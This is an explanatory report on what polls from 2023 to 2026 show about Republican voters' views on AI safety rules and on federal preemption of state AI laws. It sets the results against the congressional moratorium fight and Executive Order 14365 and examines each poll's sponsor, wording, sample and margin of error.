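# What Republican voters told pollsters about AI regulation and safety, 2023–2025

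## Who polled Republican voters about AI, and what was Congress deciding?

Between 2023 and 2025, research centres, campaign groups and a technology trade association polled Americans on whether government should regulate artificial intelligence (AI), and many of them published the Republican answers separately. Those answers mattered because Republicans, who held the White House and both chambers of Congress in 2025, were divided over state AI laws. Party leaders tried more than once to stop states from enforcing them, while Republican governors and several Republican senators objected. Each side wanted to show that the party's voters agreed with it.

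The leaders wanted federal law to override state law, which lawyers call preemption. The law firm Ropes & Gray traces the doctrine to the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which state law gives way where the two conflict. Congress had passed no significant AI law, but 38 states adopted AI measures in 2025 alone, on subjects as different as patient consent and bias in automated decisions.

### From the budget bill to the executive order

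On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a large budget bill that included the AI moratorium. The moratorium would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with limited exceptions. The definition of an automated decision system was broad enough to cover any statistical process whose score or recommendation materially influences a human decision, according to DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025). The bill offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, defended the moratorium in committee, arguing that small companies could not navigate 50 legislatures, and said he hoped it would not need to run the full ten years. Frank Pallone, the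 committee's senior Democrat, called it a "giveaway to big tech".

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a fast-track process that avoids the filibuster, but the Senate's Byrd Rule excludes provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on funding. States would have had to pause their AI laws to remain eligible for additional money from a federal broadband programme known as BEAD. Poll questions about a flat ten-year ban no longer described the bill before the Senate.

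Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed Cruz's version, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who worried about losing state laws on child safety and privacy, agreed with Cruz on a five-year pause with exemptions, but the deal collapsed. On 1 July she joined Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, and others in an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate adopted the amendment 99–1. Three days later, Trump signed the budget bill without the moratorium.

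That vote is weaker evidence of opposition to preemption than it looks, because Cruz, who had led the push for preemption, also voted to strike the provision. Thom Tillis of North Carolina was the only senator to vote against removing it. In the House, Brett Guthrie, chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working for preemption.

The next attempt came in the autumn, with the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) named David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, as leaders of the push. Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state rules. Lawmakers on both chambers' defence committees resisted. By 2 December Scalise was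 telling reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision and that the leadership was looking for other places to put it, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

On 11 December 2025, without waiting for Congress to pass a preemption law, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list would lose access to part of the remaining broadband money. The order also directed White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws but spare state rules on child safety, most rules on data centres, and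 the states' own purchase and use of AI. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that those exceptions were missing from an earlier draft, which leaked and drew opposition from Republican lawmakers and others.

The moratorium would have overridden state AI laws, but an executive order cannot do so by itself. Ropes & Gray explain that an order is neither a statute nor a regulation authorised by Congress, so companies must keep obeying a state's AI law until a court strikes it down.

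### Where preemption stood at the end of 2026

A year after the order, Congress had still not passed a preemption law. The White House sent Congress a legislative framework on 20 March 2026 asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". By then the administration was pressing Republican states as well as Democratic ones. Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) reported the administration's involvement in state AI work, even where Republicans led that work, and discussed the case of Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency, sought comment on a proposed statement that its governing law already overrides some state AI rules. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. In May, Colorado replaced its law on algorithmic discrimination, which the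 executive order had singled out, with a milder one before any court had ruled on the original.

The bills became narrower over the year. Obernolte, who defended the moratorium in 2025, worked with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a draft that Roll Call described in June (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would create federal oversight of the most advanced models and, in exchange, bar states from placing new obligations on their developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. State laws that protect minors would remain in force, as would general laws that also apply to AI.

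In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was still elusive and that Trump opposed regulation. Democrats then won the midterm elections and are set to hold both chambers from January 2027 (Smith et al., *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would stand. That is close to the reverse of what the House voted for in May 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that sponsors are rewriting the leading House bill toward floor preemption.

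### Who paid for the polls

Pew Research Center takes no position on AI legislation. It asks the same questions year after year, which makes it the best source on change over time, though its questions are general and seldom match a bill before Congress. Gallup also has a long record as an independent pollster, but it ran its AI surveys with the Special Competitive Studies Project. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, founded that non-profit to help the United States compete with China in technology.

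The other main sponsors each wanted something from Congress. Daniel Colson founded the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) in 2023 to argue for oversight of AI and, above all, for policies against catastrophic risks. In an early release, AIPI wrote that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion", and it described its mission as pressing lawmakers to act. Its polls are worth taking seriously, but its press releases call for some care. For example, the announcement of its first poll, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023), gives the share of voters who think AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% in the opening lines and 86% further down.

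The Institute for Family Studies is a think tank that promotes marriage and family life. Its AI polling gave national conservatives, the wing of the right that puts family and workers ahead of free markets, figures to use against the technology industry. The institute opposed the moratorium. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, in the Journal of Cyber Policy, reports the institute's survey of 763 people who had voted in 2024, conducted while the budget bill was before the Senate. The institute polled voters again in November, during the debate over the defence bill.

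Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children's use of media and technology, also took a side in the debate. It led 77 organisations in asking congressional leaders to reject the ban on state enforcement, and in the same month published a poll of 1,022 voters, *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI Laws*.

TechNet, which describes itself in *Large Bipartisan Majority of Americans Want a Single National AI Development Policy* as a network of technology chief executives and senior executives, took the opposite side. Its president, Linda Moore, wanted Congress to adopt one national policy instead of a "patchwork" of state laws. She cited TechNet's polling as evidence that the public believes Washington must lead.

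These sponsors all hired outside firms to do the interviewing, which is ordinary practice. The AI Policy Institute and the Institute for Family Studies used YouGov, and TechNet used Morning Consult. Hiring a reputable firm protects a client from the charge of inventing answers, but it offers much less protection against slanted questions, because the client usually has a large say in the wording and decides which results to put in the headline.

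### Reading the numbers

These polls surveyed different groups of people. Pew interviews adults, including those who are not registered or never vote. TechNet surveyed registered voters, and the Institute for Family Studies surveyed only people who voted in 2024. A senator worried about the next election has more reason to care about the two narrower groups. The difference in who was surveyed may also explain part of any gap between two polls' results.

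Pollsters also define "Republican" differently. Some count only people who call themselves Republicans. Pew adds independents who lean towards the party (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). In the November release that RCN America Virginia (2025) reposted, the Institute for Family Studies reported on Trump voters, a group that includes independents and former Democrats who chose Trump but excludes loyal Republicans who stayed at home. The three groups overlap heavily but are not interchangeable, and headlines about "Republicans" rarely specify which one the pollster meant.

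How respondents were recruited matters more. Pew draws home addresses at random from across the country, so nearly every adult has some chance of being selected for its panel. Survey researchers call this a probability panel, and Gallup maintains one too. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, which people volunteer to join, and weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population in age, sex, education, past vote and other traits. Opt-in polls are cheap and fast, so a campaign group that needs a figure before a Senate vote will nearly always buy one.

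A forced-choice question, which offers set alternatives and no "not sure", makes opinion look firmer than it is because it leaves no room for the undecided. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters in which about 8 in 10 favoured careful development and 2 in 10 preferred speed. Those two answers account for nearly everyone, though many people have hardly thought about the subject. By contrast, when the Institute for Family Studies asked about the moratorium, 27% of respondents took neither side.

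Agreement bias means that people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads to them. TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Toplines Document* (2025) contains many agree-or-disagree items, including the statement that a patchwork of state laws would entrench big AI developers and make it harder for small companies to compete. Someone with no view on this can easily agree. The usual remedy is to read the opposite statement to a random half of the sample and compare the results. Common Sense Media's poll had a related fault, since one of its statements against the ban included a reason, the danger to children online. Agreement with that statement mixes opinions about Congress and children's safety, which no later analysis can separate.

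Last, the arithmetic. Even a perfectly random sample differs from the population by chance, and the margin of error describes how much. For a share $p$ among $n$ respondents, at the usual 95% level of confidence, it is

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin of error is widest when opinion splits evenly, so pollsters generally quote it for $p = 0.5$. A sample of 1,000 then has a margin of about ±3.1 percentage points. Republicans are a subgroup, a part of the sample that pollsters report separately, and a national poll of ordinary size may include only 400 of them. Their margin is $1.96 \times \sqrt{0.25/400} = 0.049$, or about ±5 points. The Institute for Family Studies surveyed 763 voters, so if roughly half of them chose Trump, any figure for Trump voters also has a margin of about ±5 points.

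Comparisons have larger margins of error than single figures. If 400 Republicans split 48% to 42% on a question, the margin of error on the six-point lead is about ±9 points, so either side could be ahead. For a gap between 400 Republicans and 400 Democrats, the margin is about ±7 points. Many of the results on AI show one side ahead by two or three to one, which is a bigger lead than these margins, but small differences between the parties or from one year to the next often fall within them.

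The formula understates the error in opt-in panels because it assumes random selection, and panel members volunteer. Weighting can give a sample the right share of Republicans over 65, but those who join an online panel may still think differently from those who never would, and the formula doesn't account for that difference. The AI Policy Institute's first poll, of 1,001 voters, reported a margin of ±3.3 points, while the formula gives ±3.1. The extra 0.2 points probably reflect the precision lost in weighting. The reported margin doesn't include the error from relying on volunteers, which a larger sample of the same volunteers would not remove.

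## Do Republican voters want AI safety rules, and whom do they trust to make them?

Most Republicans in national polls on AI between 2023 and 2026 wanted safety rules, usually by a smaller majority than Democrats. Fewer of them had confidence in the federal government to regulate AI, though their confidence rose after Donald Trump returned to office. Most also lacked confidence in technology companies.

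### Fear of AI and the race with China

The AI Policy Institute surveyed registered voters for its first poll from 18 to 21 July 2023. It found that 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*. The three-point difference is well within the margin of error, so the poll doesn't show that either party was more worried.

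Republicans were less united on the remedy. They favoured a legally mandated pause in AI research by two to one, but fewer than half, though still the largest group, wanted the federal government to regulate AI thoroughly, compared with 58% of all voters. AIPI announced "overwhelming bipartisan support" for guardrails, which overstated Republican support for thorough regulation.

People can also easily agree that something "could eventually" happen. In April 2025, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked whether AI will threaten the future of humanity, and 53% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats said yes, as Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues report in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. The drop from 78% to 53% is probably due more to the change in wording from "could" to "will" than to Republicans changing their minds.

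Opponents of regulation often argue that it would let China win the AI race. AIPI tested that argument in a June 2024 poll of 1,040 people, published by TIME. In each party, 75% preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". But the wording favoured caution, because the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries and, as TIME quoted it, mentioned no drawbacks.

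Trump voters were divided when a 2026 Politico poll asked respondents to choose between AI that is safe and well regulated, even if China develops it faster, and beating China with fewer safeguards. Those who identified with his MAGA movement split 42% to 42%, while 54% of his other voters put safety first, according to Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026). A second Politico poll, in September, had a similar result, according to Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026). Although 63% of all respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, respondents were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

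### Is the support shallow?

In spring 2025, Gallup also asked about a tradeoff, but a milder one. Respondents chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer such rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats chose to keep the rules. Among all adults, only 9% chose faster development, and 11% were unsure.

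Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep, a serious gap because Congress had passed hardly any AI rules for the government to "maintain". Adding data security also made the option more attractive. Someone worried about hackers stealing bank details could choose it without wanting any limit on what AI companies build. Slower development is also easier to accept than a Chinese lead, especially since 79% of adults in the same survey thought it important for the United States to have the more advanced technology.

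Republican support was lower when the question used a harsher word. In the Massachusetts poll, a slim majority of Republicans (54%) supported "strict" government regulation of AI, compared with 66% of Democrats. Eichen and colleagues call the parties "of one mind", and they found that party had no significant effect once they adjusted for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology. But ideology is a large part of what separates Republicans from Democrats, so adjusting for it removes much of the 12-point gap that a politician would want to know about.

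Polls may find support for rules because they give people only one side of the argument. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation designed its surveys to avoid this problem. From 30 July to 7 August 2025, it briefed 1,202 adults on each proposal, then showed them the arguments for and against it before asking them to decide. Experts on both sides had checked that the text was accurate and balanced and that the arguments were the strongest available.

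The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey whose main proposals covered AI programs that make important decisions about people, in areas such as health care, banking and hiring. Between 59% and 69% of respondents found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that so much caution would hurt innovation, and between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favour convincing. After reading both, 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats wanted such programs to pass a government test before anyone could use them. Government audits of programs already in use were supported by 82% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats, and 77% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats wanted companies to disclose, on request, how they had trained the programs.

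Many people must have found both sides convincing and still chosen the rules, so support doesn't collapse as soon as voters hear an objection. But this doesn't show whether it would survive a long campaign in which Trump and other party leaders attacked a particular bill. The respondents also came from opt-in panels, and the briefing compared the proposals to the way government "requires testing new drugs", a familiar comparison that probably raised support. The questions also didn't cover the most powerful general-purpose models, which are the main concern of AI safety groups.

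The programme's results were steady over time, with overall support for the government test at 81% in March 2024 and 79% in 2025. This is weak evidence of firm opinion, though, since people who answer at random also produce steady totals. Asking the same people the same question twice is a better check. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center re-interviewed 1,241 adults after about four months in 2026. Their two answers on how AI would affect the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one, according to the centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So opinions about AI's effects are not random. The centre gives no such correlation for its question on regulation.

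### Trust in the government as regulator

Pew's surveys, which group independents who lean toward a party with that party, show Republicans becoming less worried about AI. The share who were "more concerned than excited" about its growing use in daily life fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in June 2025, while the Democratic share rose from 46% to 51%. Most of the other half of Republicans in 2025 felt equally concerned and excited, and only about one in ten Republicans were more excited than concerned.

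In 2024, while Joe Biden was president, Pew asked whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Among Republicans, 55% worried more that it would not go far enough, as did 64% of Democrats (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*). But 70% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 54% of Democrats. If everyone answered both questions, at least a quarter of Republicans held both views.

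By March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, Republican opinion seemed to have reversed. Anderson and Bishop report that in a Pew survey of 3,605 adults, 54% of Republicans trusted "the U.S." to regulate AI effectively and 38% did not. Among Democrats, 36% trusted it and 56% did not.

Both the president and the question had changed between the surveys, though. The first survey asked about confidence in the US government, while the second asked about trust in the United States, the European Union and China. Someone who thinks little of federal agencies may still trust the United States when it is listed alongside the other two. Only a third of Republicans trusted the EU, and 81% distrusted China.

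In February 2026 Pew repeated the 2024 question to 5,119 adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that the share without confidence in the government had fallen from 70% to 61% among Republicans and risen from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The wording was the same, so it cannot explain these shifts. A general loss of faith in government would have moved both parties the same way. The most likely cause is the new president, since one would expect the parties to move in opposite directions after the White House changed hands.

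That accounts for nine points among Republicans, but not for the much larger difference between the 61% who lacked confidence in "the U.S. government" in 2026 and the 38% who distrusted "the U.S." a year earlier, both under Trump. Most of that difference probably comes from the wording. Some of it could be disappointment with the administration, but no one can say how much, because Pew did not try both wordings on the same sample. Comparing the 70% with the 54% doesn't show that Republicans came to trust federal regulators, because the two figures come from different questions. CBS News also found Republicans divided over whether government policy would ensure that people use AI appropriately.

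### Distrust of technology companies

Republicans who doubt the government may not want to leave AI to the industry either. In Pew's 2024 survey, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Republicans had slightly less confidence in the government than in the companies.

The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for curbs on large technology firms, reported that 54% of Trump voters and 70% of all voters in a poll believed tech companies whose executives had embraced Trump were just trying to appeal to him. The group used this result in its campaign against the AI moratorium, but the question was about sincerity, not AI, and a voter can think an executive is flattering the president and still see no need for new rules.

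Republican distrust of the companies has also weakened. By February 2026 Pew's figure for distrust had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats. The Washington Times (2026) reports the same shift in a survey of company reputations. OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, and partisan gaps also grew for Meta, Nvidia and X. Anthropic, first included in the survey in 2026, had a gap of only one point. The industry's closer relations with the administration may have helped its reputation on the right, although neither survey tested that.

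People who trust neither government nor companies might prefer independent experts. Gallup found that 72% of adults wanted independent experts to run safety tests, against 48% for the government and 37% for each company. Independent experts also came first, with 48%, when Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked people in October 2026 to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. A new federal agency had 33% and AI companies 21% (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). These figures are for the whole public, and Republicans may rank the choices differently.

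### Where the parties agreed and differed in 2026

Two university polls conducted at the same time in early 2026 seemed to disagree about whether Republicans or Democrats were more likely to favour regulating AI. Annenberg asked 1,330 adults on a probability panel whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats, counting leaners, said "too little". Vanderbilt University polled 1,032 adults and found that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*.

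Vanderbilt's five-point Republican lead could be due to chance. Annenberg's 24-point gap is too large for that, but respondents were partly judging the government's record while Trump was president. A Republican who likes both Trump and AI rules could reasonably answer "about the right amount". Thirty-eight percent of Republicans gave that answer, compared with 13% of Democrats. Only 7% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats chose "too much", the answer that most clearly signals opposition to regulation.

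When Annenberg asked again in June and July, the share answering "too little" had risen to 58% among Republicans and 80% among Democrats. The five-point rise among Republicans could be chance, since the poll included only about 500 of them. In October, Navigator Research found that 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats wanted more regulation. The size of the party gap depends on the question; it was 22 points in Annenberg's poll and 13 in Navigator's.

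AI still divides the parties less than most issues do. In a survey reported in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 22% of each party said "about the same", compared with 6% or 7% on immigration.

The largest majorities came from sponsored polls. In May 2026 Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters, excluding those who only lean Republican, for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. In the group's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), when asked how to oversee advanced AI, 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing, 17% preferred voluntary testing by companies and 12% wanted no testing standards. This was the survey's most useful question because it offered two real alternatives to regulation,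 but it had no "not sure" option and did not mention any cost of mandatory tests.

Several of the other questions were leading. The survey opened with a question about terrorists and hostile governments exploiting AI. The next two questions presented safeguards as Trump's own idea, and 89% agreed with one that began by citing his interview on Fox News. Another asked respondents to choose between statements from David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Sacks's "We've got to let the private sector cook" got 12%, and Bessent's promise to keep things safe got 71%. The wording favoured Bessent, since it offered a promise of safety as the alternative to a slang phrase. A later question offered a drug-style safety review, government approval before release, or "neither", so the 91% who chose one of the first two had no deregulatory policy to choose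 instead. The 71% support for mandatory testing is less suspect, but those respondents had already read the questions about terrorists and Trump.

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll is more informative about the parties because it asked voters in both about many different choices. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels. The figures below come from the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), and "Republicans" are people who call themselves Republican.

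| Position | Republicans | Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory safety standards, over no regulation | 77% | 82% |
| Export controls on AI for China, Russia and other adversaries | 72% | 61% |
| Formal safety review under consideration at the White House | 66% | 64% |
| Government testing for national security risks | 65% | 56% |
| Formal review before release, over light-touch oversight | 64% | 76% |
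| Required government review, over voluntary review | 62% | 70% |
| Government-led safety standards, over company-led ones | 61% | 67% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, over no regulation | 56% | 73% |

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on the poll, calls partisan differences "negligible" and puts the widest at 11 points, on export controls. Its own topline results contradict this, with gaps of 12 points on the choice between formal review and light-touch oversight and 17 points on the choice between a temporary ban and no regulation. With about 340 Republicans in the sample, and allowing for the weighting, gaps of less than about ten points could be due to chance, but these two are larger.

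Republican and Democratic voters agree that companies building the most advanced AI should meet mandatory safety standards. Republicans are at least as supportive as Democrats when the purpose is to protect the country from foreign adversaries. They are less supportive of a ban, or of formally reviewing models rather than leaving companies to do most of the testing themselves.

Part of the gap between the parties also depends on whose proposal it is. Republican support for formal review was almost the same when the question described it as something White House officials were considering (66%) as when it asked respondents to choose between formal review and light-touch oversight (64%). Democratic support was lower for the White House version, at 64% compared with 76%. The two questions also differ in form, so Trump's involvement may not explain the whole difference.

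## Did Republican voters oppose blocking state AI laws, and would it change their vote?

When pollsters asked only about blocking state AI laws, more Republicans opposed the idea than supported it. When a question also offered a national standard, Republicans leaned towards a single set of rules. There is limited evidence that Republican candidates would lose votes within their own party by backing preemption of state laws, and most of it comes from red states.

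### Polls about a ban

YouGov's *Policy Support* (2025), which names no sponsor, asked the plainest question. From 19 to 21 May 2025, just before the House vote, it asked 1,149 adult citizens whether they supported or opposed "Banning U.S. states from regulating artificial intelligence for the next 10 years". The item was part of a long list that also included a $5,000 baby bonus and a luxury jet from Qatar. Among Republicans, 55% opposed the ban, 21% supported it and 24% were not sure. Among Trump voters, 53% opposed it and 23% supported it.

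Echelon Insights also polled registered voters in mid-May, for Common Sense Media, and found weaker Republican opposition, according to Mashable's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act contains a very unpopular AI provision* (2025). Republicans opposed putting a ten-year ban on state AI laws in the budget bill by 50% to 31%. Some may have accepted the ban because they wanted Trump's bill to pass.

Common Sense Media reported that 78% of Republicans in the same poll agreed with a statement that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". Disagreeing meant supporting forcing states to do so. The same people answered both questions, so the 28-point difference between the 50% and the 78% comes from the questions. The 50% is the better estimate of opposition to the ban, because the 78% agreed with an argument against it.

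On 18 June the Institute for Family Studies, again using YouGov, asked 763 voters whether they strongly or somewhat supported, strongly or somewhat opposed, or were not sure about "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". The institute reported that 55% opposed the legislation and 18% supported it, and that Trump voters opposed it by a margin of more than 20 points. The question described the original flat ban, although the Senate was by then considering Cruz's version.

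In November the institute asked voters whether they supported using a military spending bill to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence". Among Trump voters, 43% opposed this, 25% supported it and 32% were unsure. The institute announced in its November release that "majorities across parties" rejected the idea, but among Trump voters only a plurality did.

It is also ten points below the 53% of Trump voters who opposed the ban in YouGov's May survey, a slightly larger gap than chance would easily explain. The wording differed, with one question mentioning ten years and the other a military bill. The White House was also backing preemption by November, which may have made some Trump voters hesitate to oppose it.

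The institute counts a September survey among its polls on preemption, but that survey asked whether Congress should first make chatbots safer for children or pass legislation, such as preemption, to advance and subsidise the AI industry. Respondents chose child safety by nine to one. Someone who chose it could still accept preemption once Congress had protected children.

### The margin of error of a lead

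A lead has a larger margin of error than a single percentage because a voter who moves from one side to the other changes it twice, taking a vote from one total and adding it to the other. If a share $a$ of $n$ respondents opposes a ban and a share $b$ supports it, then

$$\text{margin of the lead} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a+b-(a-b)^2}{n}}$$

Echelon found 50% of Republicans opposed and 31% in favour, a lead of 19 points. If it interviewed about 400 Republicans, the margin of error on that lead is $1.96\sqrt{(0.81-0.0361)/400} = 0.086$, or about ±9 points. The institute's November poll had a lead of 18 points, 43% to 25%, and with about 400 Trump voters the margin is about ±8 points.

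Weighting increases both margins of error. YouGov reported that the weights in its May survey had a mean of one and a standard deviation of 0.819, which multiplies the margin of error by $\sqrt{1+0.819^2}$, or about 1.29. If the other two polls needed similar weighting, their margins of error would be roughly ±11 and ±10 points. Even then, chance is unlikely to explain either lead.

### Polls that offered a national policy

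TechNet's polls seem to point the other way. In June 2025 Morning Consult asked 2,065 registered voters to choose between "a single national development policy around artificial intelligence" and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies", with no "not sure" option. Respondents chose the national policy by 71% to 29%, with similar results in both parties, according to TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025).

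Most of the persuasive material came after that question. Respondents read that states had considered more than 1,000 AI bills and said how concerned they were that this would make it harder to beat China. They then considered a series of statements favouring national rules, several about startups and small companies. When Morning Consult repeated the original question, 76% chose the national policy. In November it put a similar series of questions to another 1,978 voters for TechNet, and the share choosing the national policy rose from 71% to 75%.

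So the one-sided questions added only four or five points. The first 71% wasn't entirely unprompted either, because respondents had just considered a statement about the benefits of a single national standard. The larger problem is that respondents couldn't choose both federal and state rules. Echelon found that 73% of voters wanted both levels of government to regulate AI. Many of them would probably pick TechNet's national policy as the closer of the two options to their view, and they could also oppose a ban on state laws without contradicting themselves.

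If 71% of Republicans prefer a national policy and 50% oppose the ban, roughly 21% or more must do both, because the two shares add up to 121%. In TechNet's own June poll, 70% agreed that national standards "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents". People who believe that can choose a national policy without wanting to stop states from passing laws. The moratorium would have blocked state laws without creating any national policy.

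Less than four weeks after its November poll for TechNet, Morning Consult got a very different result for the Tech Oversight Project. It asked 1,800 registered voters whether states should be able to pass AI laws to address local needs, or should be prohibited from doing so to spare companies a patchwork of rules. Respondents favored allowing state laws by 57% to 24%, with 18% not sure. Giving a reason for each side made the question fairer, but it began with Trump's executive order, so some people may have been answering based on their view of Trump.

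In *National AI Toplines* (2025), the advocacy group Demand Progress reported an online survey of 2,257 likely voters, conducted on 24 and 25 November, that asked about both a ban on state AI laws and a national standard. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, identified the pollster as Tavern Research. When the survey described a bill to prevent states from regulating AI, Republicans said by 47% to 41% that states should be allowed to make their own laws. Even if the sample included 750 Republicans, the margin of error on that six-point lead would be about ±7 points, so Republicans may have been evenly divided.

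Later in the survey, respondents chose between a single national standard that states could not add to and a federal minimum that states could add to. Republicans preferred the single standard by 46% to 38%, while voters as a whole preferred the minimum by 53% to 34%. Offering a federal standard turned a small Republican lead for state laws into a small lead for preemption. This result is more persuasive than TechNet's because the alternative was realistic and respondents could answer "not sure." It also ran counter to Demand Progress's campaign against preemption.

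Party loyalty may have contributed. Before answering, respondents read that Republicans wanted preemption in the defence bill and Democrats were trying to keep it out. In one of those questions, 44% of Republicans agreed with the Republican argument that Congress shouldn't block a policy that could increase innovation, and 32% agreed with the Democratic one. Yet when next asked whether states should still be free to go beyond a federal minimum, Republicans said yes by 44% to 40%. These small leads in opposite directions suggest that many Republicans had no settled view.

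| Poll | Choice offered | Respondents | Block states, or one national policy | Allow state laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov, May 2025 | Ten-year ban, support or oppose | Republicans | 21% | 55% |
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | Ten-year ban in the budget bill, support or oppose | Republicans | 31% | 50% |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Ban in a military spending bill, support or oppose | Trump voters | 25% | 43% |
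| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Whether states may make their own AI laws | Republicans | 41% | 47% |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Single national standard or federal minimum | Republicans | 46% | 38% |
| TechNet, November 2025 | One national policy or 50 state policies | Registered voters | 71% | 29% |
| Tech Oversight Project, December 2025 | Prohibit state laws or allow them | Registered voters | 24% | 57% |

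### Who should take the lead?

In 2026 polls, more Republicans wanted the federal government to lead on regulating AI than wanted the states to. In February and March, 48% of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the federal government should take the lead, while 15% preferred the states and 37% were not sure. In the 2026 Politico poll, 59% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to set the rules and 24% wanted to leave it to the states. Neither question was about whether federal rules should override state ones, and someone can want the federal government to lead without wanting states to stop regulating AI.

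Question wording also affects the answers here. Echelon found in 2025 that 53% of all voters trusted state and local leaders more than Congress to regulate AI appropriately, while 15% trusted politicians and regulators in Washington more. Annenberg's figures for all adults were nearly the reverse, with 52% for federal leadership and 15% for the states. The polls were nine months apart, but a more likely explanation is that people dislike politicians in Congress and still see AI as a national problem.

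Opinion is more divided when polls offer more options. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters who should oversee AI, and 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, according to Balara. About one in ten wanted no regulation. TechNet's November poll, taken a few weeks before the executive order, also found little support for presidential control. Asked who should decide on AI laws, 49% of voters chose Congress and 17% the president.

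### Would preemption cost Republicans votes?

Demand Progress asked voters how they would react if their member of Congress supported a bill blocking state AI laws. Among Republicans, 40% said they would be less likely to vote for that member, 35% said more likely and 25% were not sure. The five-point difference is within the margin of error. Independents reacted much more negatively, with 49% less likely and 25% more likely, so a Republican in a close race might have more to fear from independents than from Republican voters.

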